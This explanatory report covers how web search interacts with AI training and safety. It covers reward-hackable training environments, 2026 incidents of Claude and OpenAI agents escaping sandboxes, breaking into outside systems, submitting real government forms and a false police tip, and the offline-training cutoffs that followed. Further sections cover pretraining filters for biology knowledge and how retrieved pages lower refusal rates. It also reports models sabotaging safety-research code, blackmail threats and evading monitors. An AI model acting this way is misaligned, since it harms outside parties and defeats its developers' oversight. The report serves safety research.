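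Anthropic had already reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April 2026, and during the freeze flagged more than 10 per cent of those in its production mix. The faults included broken tasks and misconfigurations, so the share that rewarded cheating may have been smaller. Anthropic reinstated the flagged environments only after fixing them. But human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer.

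Anthropic trained one of its larger models on 80 real training environments that it knew were open to cheating, to see what effect such environments can have. The resulting model strongly pursued high scores and would take potentially harmful actions to get them. In simulated security exercises, it tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, more so than the same model before this training or several of Anthropic's public models.

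The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. It doesn't show that ordinary training has an effect of that size, because Anthropic picked 80 faulty environments and left out the sound ones that would normally dilute their effect. Another model simulated the results of every tool call, and the environments weren't specifically search tasks. Anthropic doesn't think that cheating in training is the only cause of its models' misbehaviour.

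Detecting workarounds and scoring them 0 can train the model to use the ones the detector misses, because those still score 1. Anthropic built a classifier to detect escape attempts in its training environments, and modified the version used there to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Removing impossible tasks and giving credit for an honest "not found" don't carry the same risk, because they remove the reason to look for a workaround.

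### How search results can still reach the weights

The mask covers text that comes straight from the search tool, but page content can still enter training when the model restates it in its own words. *R-Search* (2025) presents a training method that does this deliberately. It masks the retrieved documents but trains the model on the evidence it writes out from them, so that it gets better at selecting and combining outside knowledge. When an attempt scores well, training makes that written evidence, including the facts in it, more probable. Because the page is still in the context, the model can copy the evidence from it, and it's uncertain how much the model could later recall without the page.

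A model can learn from pages more directly through saved transcripts. A developer may record a model's successful searches and use them as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to predict the example text much as it does in pretraining. *To Answer or to Abstain* describes an optional stage of this type before RL. If the developer trains on whole transcripts without masking the pages, the model is trained to predict the pages word for word.

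A developer can train on text by mistake even when it intends to exclude it. Anthropic found that a fraction of its training runs had included a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before an answer), which the company tries hard to keep out because training on it might teach models to hide their reasoning. Several misconfigurations in its training software caused the error. A mask on retrieved pages could fail in a similar way, because it also depends on software that labels every token correctly.

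A developer can have a model write articles or question-and-answer pairs from search results, then add these to the training text, which leaves no retrieved text to mask. Experiments with documents from other sources suggest how strongly such synthetic documents could affect a model. MPost's *Anthropic Study Reveals Claude AI Developing Deceptive Behaviors Without Explicit Training* (2025) describes one in which Anthropic's researchers added documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks to a model's training text, then used RL on tasks where such cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and then misbehaved in ways that nobody had trained. In one test, it sabotaged code for safety research in 12 per cent of trials. The RL also contributed, so the result doesn't show what the documents would have done alone.

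Stories on the web may have a similar influence. Anthropic believes that Claude's threats of blackmail came from online text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. This is the company's explanation for a finished model's behavior, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

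Page content can also reach a second model through distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's output. Suppose the teacher searches for the treatment of organophosphate poisoning, reads the hospital's page and writes a correct answer. The developer then trains the student on the question and answer without the page, so the student has to store the antidote in its weights to reproduce the answer. A mask on retrieved text wouldn't prevent this, because the answer is the teacher's own writing. A filter on the teacher's searches therefore also filters the student's training data, though this is an inference from how distillation works, not an experimental result. If the teacher had read the forum thread on more toxic compounds instead, the developer would need to catch the chemistry in the teacher's answers before training the student on them.

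## Why have AI developers taken training and testing off the live web?

A model that uses the live web during training or testing can affect the sites it visits as well as learn from them. In 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems and sent false information to public bodies during testing. The companies decided they couldn't yet supervise training and testing on the live web reliably enough, and in October they moved much of it offline.

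### From the July break-ins to the October cutoffs

In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents were running without the usual safety guardrails because OpenAI expected a sandbox to contain them, according to Business Standard, an Indian newspaper. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems from an outside tester's environment that was mistakenly connected to the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions after the institute deliberately gave it internet access.

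Both companies began with narrower measures. Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations, then resumed them with internet access off by default. OpenAI reduced the connections that models in training and testing might use to reach the internet, but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. On 20 September, a model in training reached the internet from an environment that OpenAI had meant to keep offline. The company paused training of its most capable models and resumed it on 1 October.

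Anthropic published further cases on 9 October, many of them from ordinary tasks. Search Engine Journal describes an unreleased research model that submitted a real government form because the practice copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it. Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms.

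The model sent the tip on 18 July. The police system flagged it as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover it until 28 September, a delay the police department called unacceptable. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins, but they are arguably a better reason for a general cutoff. Taking only the dangerous tests offline requires the developer to know beforehand which tests are dangerous, and nobody would have classed filling in example forms as a high-risk evaluation.

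### Which activities the cutoffs cover

Anthropic's cutoff now applies to all of its internal evaluations. It previously applied only to cybersecurity evaluations and some others that the company considered high-risk. Anthropic has also dropped some public tests and moved others offline. For training, it repairs or removes tasks that reward workarounds.

The cutoff doesn't cover employees' everyday use of Claude. A ban on live evaluations wouldn't have prevented one of the October cases, in which Mythos 5 obtained data that a state agency charges for while an Anthropic researcher was using the model internally. For internal use, Anthropic relies on software that detects and blocks such actions. Outside organisations that test its models' cyber skills follow separate guidance, which still allows a test to use the internet if necessary. Anthropic then works with the tester to determine whether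 they can reliably detect and stop a model that exceeds its permitted scope.

On 23 October, OpenAI announced that it was cutting off internet access for all frontier models during training. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", so some tests may still use it. The word "frontier" also excludes the training of smaller models.

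Neither company announced a change to the searches its customers run, so a model may train entirely on stored pages and start using live ones on the day of its release. The risks differ before and after release. A released Claude model runs with classifiers that check its inputs and outputs. Testers of cyber skills often work with those safeguards reduced, and they may run a test thousands of times. In training, the score may also reward an unauthorised action.

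Anthropic will restore access once it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch behaviour like that in the October report. Its new blocking measures stopped every reported case it tested them on. That is a weak test, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. Evidence of reliability would have to come from cases the designers hadn't seen.

OpenAI's condition is vaguer. It will keep frontier training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but it hasn't described those safeguards, as Engadget points out. OpenAI based the decision on the current state of alignment research (work on making models behave as their developers intend), monitoring systems and the security of internet infrastructure. It can improve its own monitoring, but much of the internet's security depends on people who run other websites, so part of the condition is outside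 its control.

### How models practise on a stored web

OpenAI's replacement for the live web is a cached version that it calls an "offline world". Models can still learn to browse, search and use applications there, according to a company statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). Agents keep their browsers, coding environments and tools for operating a computer, but cannot use them to reach live sites. They may communicate only with other agents that OpenAI has authorised.

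An agent in training might have to find out when a town council next meets and register a resident to speak. On the live web, the agent would search, open the council's page and fill in the form, and a clerk would receive a registration for somebody who doesn't exist. On a stored web, the query goes to the developer's own index and the browser opens a saved copy of the page. A link works only if the developer has saved the page it leads to.

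The form is harder to replace, because a saved page can display it but the council's server isn't there to receive the entry. For the agent to practise registering, the developer has to build an imitation of the service that accepts the form, returns a confirmation and records the result for the scorer. OpenAI seems to use both methods. UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet*, a Ukrainian news agency's summary of a TechCrunch report, mentions simulated versions of the internet alongside cached copies. Imitating a million working services would take far more work than saving a million pages, which is routine for a search company, so agents probably get to read a much wider range of sites than they can practise acting on.

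A stored web doesn't isolate a model by itself. OpenAI had already built its offline world when the model got out on 20 September. OpenAI then assigned teams of agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments, and they found vulnerabilities in almost all of the connected services it had kept for logging and similar purposes. It has since patched software and tightened its network restrictions. It reports that the agents found no route to the internet that they could "easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors", which doesn't rule out routes that were harder to exploit or easier to detect.

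### A fixed collection and an imitated search engine

Researchers had built offline substitutes for the live web before the incidents, mostly to make experiments cheaper and easier to repeat. BrowseComp-Plus, which Chen, Ma and colleagues released in 2025, uses a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. Its 830 questions come from BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of hard-to-find facts. The collection includes documents that people have checked as evidence for the answers and others that look relevant but don't help.

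Because every agent searches the same documents, a tester can change one component and measure the effect. With BM25, an older method that ranks documents by matching words, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered 55.9 per cent of the questions correctly and the small Search-R1 model only 3.86 per cent. With a newer search model that compares meanings, GPT-5 answered 70.1 per cent correctly and needed fewer searches. The collection was unchanged, so GPT-5's 14-point gain came entirely from better retrieval. Anyone who builds a stored web therefore has to consider how well its search works as well as how many pages it holds.

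The fixed collection also has a built-in advantage, because the researchers kept only those of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions for which they could collect and verify the evidence. This excluded questions that depend on pages they couldn't save, so good results on the rest don't measure how much worse an agent does when pages are missing.

ZeroSearch, a 2025 method from Sun, Qiao and colleagues, replaces stored pages during training with documents written by a second language model, which imitates a search engine. The researchers first fine-tune this second model so that a few words in its prompt make it produce either useful or misleading documents. They also give it the reference answer to each training question, so it can write a relevant document about something it hasn't learned.

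The task then gets harder as training proceeds, because the imitator returns more useless documents. The probability of a useless one at step i is

p(i) = p(start) + [(b^(i/m) − 1) ÷ (b − 1)] × [p(end) − p(start)]

where m is the total number of steps and b controls the shape of the curve. Suppose the probability rises from 0 to 50 per cent and b is 4. Halfway through, the bracket is (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or one third, so about 17 per cent of the documents are useless. Most of the increase comes in the second half, after the model has learned the basic routine of searching.

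A language model with 7 billion weights, imitating a search engine, trained search models about as well as a real search engine did, and one with 14 billion did better. The researchers estimated that 64,000 queries cost about $587 using Google results from a paid service and about $71 using the larger imitator. They tested the trained models with real Google results, so the skill carried over from invented pages to real ones. But the trained models were small and answered short factual questions. They didn't have to navigate a site, log in or decide whether to submit a form.

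ZeroSearch also changes what a content filter has to do. With no sites to block, a blocklist is useless, and any hazardous chemistry in the results would come from the imitator's weights. The developer would have to check the imitator's output or choose an imitator that lacks that knowledge.

### What a stored copy leaves out

OpenAI offers some business customers a search tool that works only from saved pages, and it is unusually frank about the tool's gaps in a help page titled *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces*. The page describes a product, not the environment in which OpenAI trains its models, and the two collections of saved pages may differ a good deal. But anyone who copies the web faces most of the same obstacles.

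Some pages are missing from the collection because their owners refuse crawlers, through robots.txt or a network that blocks bots. Others require a login or change depending on who views them. Pages that depend on scripts may be saved incomplete, since their text appears only after a browser runs the site's code. Pages that are new, rarely visited or deep within a site may never be collected.

For niche sites, OpenAI advises customers to cross-check with other sources, upload the material themselves or use live search. A model in training can't get a missing page from a user or switch to live search, so a task that depends on that page becomes impossible and can reward guessing or workarounds.

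A developer can avoid many of these failures by writing tasks from pages it already has. The council task is sound if the meeting page is in the collection and the reference answer comes from that copy. But the tasks then reflect what the collection contains. If it has few pages from specialist forums and small local sites, the model will get little practice in finding or judging such pages, even though every task it sees has an answer.

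Saved pages can also be out of date, and a model may have no way to tell. OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any given page on a schedule, and its offline results may not include when it saved the page. Suppose the saved council page lists the next meeting as 4 March, but the task's author took the answer, 8 April, from the live site. A model that reads the saved page correctly scores 0. Even if the answer matches the saved page, the model can't tell whether the "next meeting" is next month or was two years ago unless the copy has a date. Training on many undated pages could make a model less likely to check whether a source is current, which matters a great deal to users of live search.

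OpenAI also warns that its saved content may include false information and malicious instructions, so a stored collection still needs filtering.

### What isolation costs

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in October that cutting AI data centres off from the internet would mean basing research teams in them, "in Iowa or somewhere around the world". He called this a huge overhead and doubted that the security benefits would justify it for a company acting alone.

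Adler was talking about air-gapping, the physical separation of a data centre from the internet, as the technology site Lowyat.NET makes clear in *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet*. OpenAI announced a less drastic measure, which blocks the models' access to the live web but doesn't require its researchers to relocate, so his estimate of the overhead doesn't apply to the October decision. His point about acting alone still applies, at least in part, because a rival that trains on the live web avoids the expense of building a substitute.

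Isolating only the models still takes a lot of work. An anonymous OpenAI security engineer, whose role the company had confirmed, wrote on X that training runs need access to tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. A correct rule may have a gap within days because somebody has added a service. The engineer nevertheless considered the problem tractable.

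In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its higher security standards for research had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". This covers security work in general, and OpenAI didn't say how much was due to lost web access. The September pause lasted at most eleven days. Computing power may be a larger continuing expense, because OpenAI has reserved a substantial amount for agents that keep attacking its own environments. It also made these attacks part of the safety cases (structured arguments that an activity is safe enough) it uses to decide whether training can go ahead.

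### Learning to behave on a web the model has never used

There is also a safety objection to using only copies. Customers will use these models on the live web, where mistakes affect real people. A model trained only on copies may get no practice in behaving well there, and a developer that tests only on copies won't see how the model behaves there before release. Anthropic learned about the false police tip because it had run live evaluations and kept the transcripts.

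A developer can answer the first part by teaching the model restraint offline. The imitation council site could include a form that the model is instructed not to submit, and any attempt that submits it could score 0. Unlike practice on the live web, this lets the model make mistakes without affecting anyone outside. Anthropic is moving in this direction, although its cutoff concerns evaluations. The Tribune reports that the company is extending its alignment training from coding to web search and computer use.

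This works only if the model treats a real site as it treated the copies. Anthropic's preliminary investigation of the July break-ins gives some reason to doubt that it will. The testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, and when the models later found evidence of a real internet connection, they may have interpreted it as consistent with a simulation. For a model trained on thousands of imitation sites, the assumption that a site isn't real would have been correct every time, and the model could carry that assumption into a customer's browser.

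Anthropic advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to avoid claims about the environment, such as "You do not have internet access". This is a partial remedy because the instruction still applies if the environment turns out to be connected, and testers avoid making a false claim that would give the model a reason to doubt what it sees. Developers could use the same phrasing in training, so that the model's restraint doesn't depend on whether it believes a site is real.

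A developer could run a small number of live trials late in development, on public websites that it owns, with a monitor that can halt each run. The trials would show how a model acts on a connected site without involving strangers, but they would catch common faults better than rare ones. If a model submits a forbidden form once in 1,000 runs, 100 runs have only about a 10 per cent chance of showing it.

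### What developers have measured about lost capability

Neither company has published a comparison of the same frontier model trained on stored pages and on live ones. UNN, citing TechCrunch, reports that it is unknown how well OpenAI's approach works compared with letting models use the open internet. OpenAI may well be right that training doesn't need the live internet, but it hasn't released results that would let outsiders check.

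ZeroSearch is the closest evidence, and it is encouraging for simple search. It doesn't show whether the same holds for agents that work for hours across many sites, where a missing page or an unrealistic form is more likely to interfere. Training on copies is most likely to hurt performance on the tasks that copies reproduce worst, such as using sites behind a login, following news as it changes and recovering when a service fails.

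A direct test would start two copies of a model with the same weights and give them the same tasks, one using live pages and the other stored pages. Testers would then compare the copies' accuracy and unauthorised actions on live sites that the developer controls. OpenAI's rule doesn't prevent this test with a smaller model, which would also do less damage if it misbehaved. But a small model may be unable to complete long tasks with either kind of page, in which case the comparison would miss the losses that matter for a frontier model.

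## If dangerous knowledge is removed from training, does search bring it back?

Search largely brings back dangerous knowledge removed from training. Cutting off a model's web access doesn't change what it learned in pretraining, so a developer may also remove hazardous documents from the pretraining text. But a search tool may find the missing facts, and the most direct experiment on the question suggests that the model could use them almost as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

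In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on a full collection of text and others on versions of it without documents related to biological threats. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models. They kept the models' design and the amount of training the same so they could attribute any differences to the filters.

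### A keyword list and a classifier

The filters targeted proxy knowledge, meaning advanced biology that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself, so researchers can publish their methods and results without spreading anything dangerous. The team used WMDP-Bio, a public test of this knowledge whose creators had also gathered 24,453 scientific papers on the same subjects.

The first stage of the filter is a keyword list. A language model extracted specialist terms from about 15,000 of those papers, then in a second pass rejected any that weren't relevant to biological risk. The researchers also dropped terms that were too common in ordinary biology papers, which left 6,178. This stage flags any document that contains at least two of them.

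In the second stage, a classifier scores each flagged document and clears it if the score is below a threshold. The keyword search is fast enough to run on all 410 million documents in the collection, and it flags only about 8 per cent of them for the slower classifier. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train one model.

In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list flagged 98 per cent of the harmful ones, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmful. The classifier clears many of the harmless ones, but not all. One version of the two-stage filter removed a Wikipedia article about a college basketball tournament, apparently because Covid-19 had cut the tournament short.

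The researchers focused on two filters. The "strong" filter removes everything the keyword list flags, without using the classifier. It removed 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents, or roughly 35 million. The "weak" filter does the same for most of the training text but adds the classifier in the last stage of training, where it removed 4.96 per cent of the documents instead of 9.36 per cent.

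Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from the web, and the last 50 billion included more science and more questions with answers. The filtered models trained on some of the remaining text twice to reach 550 billion.

### What the filtered models lost

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test with four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent, but always choosing the longest option scores 46 per cent. Because such shortcuts work, O'Brien and colleagues removed 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a cloze format, in which the model is never shown the options together. Software measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately and picks the highest.

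They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a safeguard that developers add after pretraining. Developers train the model further so that its internal processing becomes scrambled when it encounters a chosen subject. The scores below come from EleutherAI's *deep ignorance unfiltered*, the public documentation for the baseline model.

| Model | Biology proxy, multiple choice (%) | Biology proxy, cloze (%) | Average of four general tests (%) |
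|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5 | 29.1 | 54.1 |
| Weak filter, with circuit breaking | 25.5 | 26.8 | 56.5 |

On the cloze questions, both filters reduced the model's score to about chance. On the multiple-choice questions, the unfiltered model scored 18 points above chance and the weak-filter model scored 9 points above, so that filter removed only half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may come from skill at spotting likely options, which the researchers tried to exclude but probably couldn't eliminate.

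General ability barely changed. The weak filter's apparent gain comes almost entirely from one test, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's score on that test fell from 63 to 47 per cent during the last stage of training, so a 7-point rise there is poor evidence that filtering improves a model, though it is better evidence that losing a twelfth of the documents did no broad damage.

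### How the gaps stood up to retraining

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, and earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. They regained some of the missing knowledge but still scored below the original unfiltered model.

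Circuit breaking alone failed after a small amount of the same retraining. Retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles also made it fail, but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. Circuit breaking is probably easier to undo because it leaves the knowledge in the weights and blocks its use. Retraining can quickly remove the block, but a filtered model has to learn the missing facts.

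Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.05 per cent of the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can retrain a model for 100 steps can probably continue for thousands. They expect good training documents to be harder to get than more training steps, and note that WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. A person with a search tool may need far less, because one page can answer one question without any retraining.

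### The same questions with and without the source

To test this, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts (summaries of scientific papers) from the excluded subjects. They instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a multiple-choice question about each one that an expert should be able to answer, a non-expert should struggle with, and a non-expert with the abstract should find trivial. They then tested each model twice, once with only the question (closed-book) and once with the abstract also in its context (open-book).

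EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance* reports that the filtered model scored close to chance in the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model in the open-book version. The post's chart doesn't give exact figures, but the pattern is clear enough to show that the filter removed the facts without removing the model's ability to use them.

Unlike the models that were only filtered, those that also had circuit breaking did badly on the open-book test, even though the text they were given contained the answer. Circuit breaking disrupts a model's processing of the subject wherever the text comes from, so it would presumably also stop a vaccine researcher from getting a usable summary of the same abstract. When the researchers combined retraining with the open-book test, all the defences failed.

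They also tried to fill the gaps with false information by adding rewritten papers full of errors to the last stage of training. This made the models slightly slower to learn the real facts when retrained, but it often raised their biology scores. The researchers suspect that the false papers taught the models the subject's vocabulary, which helped them guess.

### Why a model can use facts that it never learned

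Suppose you read in an abstract that the Harn borer, a beetle I made up, spends the winter only in the bark of dead larches. You can now say where it winters, although you had never heard of it before. To understand the abstract, you needed to know English and roughly what beetles, winter and bark are.

Nearly any document in the training text can help a model learn to read, for example by showing how a sentence links a cause to an effect or how a question corresponds to a statement. A specialised fact, however, may appear in only a handful of documents. Removing those documents removes the fact, but the other 92 per cent of the collection still teaches comprehension. Consistent with this, the filtered models did no worse than the unfiltered model on the last-word test, which requires following a whole passage.

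The small open-book gap also makes sense if, as EleutherAI suggests, a model does best when it can combine knowledge in its weights with the text in its context. A reader who knows the field can recognise an abbreviation or fill in a step that the abstract leaves out.

The same reasoning may explain why filtering works better on facts than on tendencies such as rudeness. O'Brien and colleagues tested two models of 1.7 billion weights that another team had trained, one of them on text without toxic and harmful material. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the other, and harmful examples in its prompt more easily led it to produce harmful text. A model can write an insult without knowing any rare facts, so removing a small set of documents would not prevent it.

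### Removing tokens instead of documents

*Deep Ignorance* kept or discarded whole documents. If a news story about farming contains one sentence on a disease, this kind of filter has to either keep that sentence or discard the whole story. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the relevant words and phrases.

The researchers used medicine as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and tried to prevent models from learning it while preserving related subjects such as biology. A classifier marked the medical tokens, using the text on both sides of each one because a word like "virus" could belong to medicine or computer security. In one version, the model received the marked tokens as input but wasn't trained to predict them, much as Search-R1 masks retrieved pages. The other version replaced the marked tokens with a placeholder, so the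 model never received them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained with placeholders in place of medical tokens predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. A model trained with whole documents removed matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth. The token-filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They did slightly worse than unfiltered models in biology and equally well in other subjects.

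Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. It made refusals easier to teach too, which is surprising because a model might seem to need some knowledge of a subject to recognise it. After training to refuse medical questions, the model with placeholders refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model and refused few ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think the token-filtered model learned to separate familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That is enough to refuse a whole field, but the filtered models were poor at telling one branch of medicine from another.

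Some of the answers suggest that a broad filter can damage comprehension too. The models repeated medical words from the question but almost always misused them, and one described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". A model this confused might struggle to understand a hospital's web page even if a search found it. Rathi and Radford didn't test this, but they list search tools among the open risks because a larger model might learn what it lacks from a few examples in its context.

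### Filtering the training text, the search results or both

For a developer, the open-book result means that a filter on one source leaves the other open.

| What the developer filters | What the model can use without searching | What a search can add |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text only | Little of the hazardous material | Most of what is missing |
| Search results only | Whatever it learned in pretraining | Little, if the filter catches the page |
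| Both | Little of the hazardous material | Little, unless a page gets through |

Even if filters remove dangerous text from both the training data and the search results, a user can paste it into the conversation, where only a check on the input or the answer could catch it.

A search filter also needs to be more accurate than a filter on training data, because a single page may contain the whole answer. The keyword list in *Deep Ignorance* missed about 2 per cent of the proxy documents in its test, yet the filtered models still scored near chance on the cloze questions. If a search filter with the same 98 per cent recall checks 20 hazardous pages, and its misses are independent, the chance that at least one page gets through is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33 per cent. Real misses probably cluster, for example on pages in a language that the filter handles badly, and a determined searcher could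 exploit that.

Later training could also return some of the missing facts to the weights if a developer filters the pretraining text but then runs reinforcement learning with an unfiltered search tool, or distils from an unfiltered teacher model. The filter therefore has to cover every later source of training text, although neither research team tested this.

The developer of an open-weight model controls only the weights. Anyone who downloads the model can connect it to any search tool, so a filter on the developer's own search service gives no protection. Pretraining filters are most valuable here because they are among the few safeguards that stay with the model, but they are incomplete because they don't control what the model retrieves through search.

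A company that keeps its weights private has more options. O'Brien and colleagues suggest connecting a filtered model to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users. A virologist could then get full answers, while strangers using the same model would have no access to the material. Rathi and Radford propose offering trusted users a separate, more capable model. They found that filtering has most of its effect early in training, so a developer could add the missing material later without retraining from scratch.

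Filtering training data also makes misuse easier to notice, even when search can restore the missing knowledge. A filtered model has to search for a hazardous fact, read about it and often reason about it in writing, and a monitor can check each of those steps, whereas a model that learned the fact in training can state it in one line. Rathi and Radford make this argument about the model's written reasoning, and it seems to apply equally to search queries and retrieved pages.

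Some developers prioritize filtering out other kinds of content. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a pretraining filter for sexual content and personal data, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future work. Such a filter would probably leave most hazardous biology in the training data.

### What a real search tool would change

In the open-book test, the researchers gave each model the right abstract. EleutherAI compares this to "perfect retrieval", with nothing noisy, misleading or contradictory in the text. A model using a search tool would have to write a query, choose among the results and identify the answer. A filtered model might lack the term needed to find the right paper, but it could still get the vocabulary from an introductory page and search again.

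Neither team gave its filtered models a search tool. EleutherAI's models couldn't have used one without further training, because they don't follow instructions. The experiment supports only the claim that a model can use a hazardous passage once it has one. How often a filtered model would find the passage by itself is unknown.

The models were also weak by current standards. The unfiltered model scored 43 per cent on the same multiple-choice questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, an open model of similar size from Meta, scored 65 per cent. Filtering could work better or worse on larger models. Rathi and Radford found that it became more effective with scale, but their largest model had only 1.8 billion weights, and they warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few documents that a filter misses. A more capable model would presumably also get more from search results.

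The hardest limit to assess is how answering questions differs from doing laboratory work. WMDP-Bio tests factual knowledge, and each open-book answer was contained in a single abstract. Laboratory work also involves judging whether a result is plausible, noticing that a step has failed and knowing what to try next. Much of this knowledge never appears in an abstract, and someone without it may not know what to ask.

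One hospital page can give a model the name of the antidote for the farm worker's poisoning, but a doctor also has to notice when the patient is getting worse and adjust the dose. If dangerous work depends heavily on that kind of skill, removing a field from pretraining may limit a model more than the open-book scores imply, because search would have to replace broad training rather than a single fact. If the work mostly follows published steps, the scores are a fair indication of how much dangerous ability search restores. A test made of single questions can't show which of these is true.

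## Does filtering search results make an assistant's answers safer?

Filtering search results makes an assistant's answers safer when a bad page causes the harm, as when a scam site supplies malicious code. It helps much less when the user asks for something harmful. Models refuse such requests less often after retrieving a relevant page, even one that warns against the harm. They can also write the harmful answer from what they learned in training. In experiments with harmful requests, checking the finished answer and training the model to search safely both worked far better than filtering queries or pages.

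### Models refuse less once they can search

*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared how five models responded to the same requests with and without search. Four were open models with about 3 to 7 billion weights, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, and the fifth was OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. On one set of harmful requests, Qwen refused 96 per cent without search and 68 per cent when it could search Wikipedia. With live web search it refused 55 or 82 per cent, depending on the software that ran the agent. GPT-4o-mini's refusal rate fell less, from 96 per cent to between 85 and 89 per cent with search.

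A judge model also scored the answers for harmfulness and agreement with stereotypes, and they generally did worse on both with search. An, Zhang and Dredze had reported a similar effect a month earlier, using an older search method on Wikipedia. Yu and colleagues extended the finding to the live web and to agents that decide when to search. They call the effect "safety degradation", and other researchers have called it "safety devolution".

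The paper also claims that search agents often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing. Its figures support this for questions that invite stereotypes, where several search agents refused less often than the uncensored models. But every uncensored model refused harmful requests less often than the search agents from the same family, though sometimes only slightly.

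In further tests with the Llama model, one retrieved document caused most of the drop. Retrieving ten documents in each of four rounds added little. Better retrieval didn't restore the refusals. Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrieved text may lead the model to treat the request as a summarising task, or that the instruction to search and answer may outweigh the instruction to be safe. Their experiments can't separate these explanations because the model receives the page and the instructions together.

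In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) separated them by choosing the page themselves. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test that covers subjects such as cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment, misinformation and copyright. For each request they collected up to five real web pages, ranging from one that opposed the harm to one that supplied what the request asked for. They tested eight open models from five families, with 3 to 32 billion weights.

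GPT-4o scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted a score of 3 or more as harmful compliance. This definition is broad because an answer can score 3 for engaging with the request without proper warnings, even if it isn't plainly dangerous, and because a quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text.

The models complied with 24.6 per cent of the requests when they had no page, and with 46.4 per cent when they fetched one. These figures come from the researchers' test of answer filters; their main comparison gives 28.7 and 47.1 per cent. In both comparisons, the prompt gave the agents the page's address, so they did not search for it themselves. In a separate test, Nawal and colleagues told 11 models to consult the web and counted how often each opened a page for a harmful request. The rate ranged from 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's o4-mini to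 85.1 per cent for the smallest Qwen model, but they did not score the answers. The 46.4 per cent figure therefore applies to an agent that has opened a relevant page, and a model that seldom opens one would be less exposed.

Part of the increase depends on how the model gets the page. Compliance was 37.9 per cent when the researchers pasted the same text into the prompt, and 38.1 per cent when the model fetched the page first and received the harmful request in the next message. Nawal and colleagues think that a model becomes less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to carry it out by fetching a page.

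Fetching first also improved accuracy on ordinary trivia questions, from 68.5 to 85.0 per cent on average, so it seems to have little downside for assistants that open links users paste in. It is harder to apply to search, because a search engine needs the request before it can find the page.

### Pages that warn against the harm

Pages of instructions and pages of warnings both made the models more compliant, though warnings did so by less. On the five-point scale, the eight models averaged 1.80 with no page, 2.91 with a page that supplied what the request asked for, and 2.25 with a page that opposed it.

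A perfect filter would remove every page that helps with the harm and leave only pages that oppose it. This would lower the score from 2.91 to 2.25, undoing about 60 per cent of the increase that retrieval caused and leaving the other 40 per cent.

This calculation is rough, because the two kinds of page may differ in length, authority and other respects. The effect of warning pages was statistically reliable in only five of the eight models. It was also much weaker in some commercial models. With copyright requests excluded, warning pages raised the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet by less than 0.1, but raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.61. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

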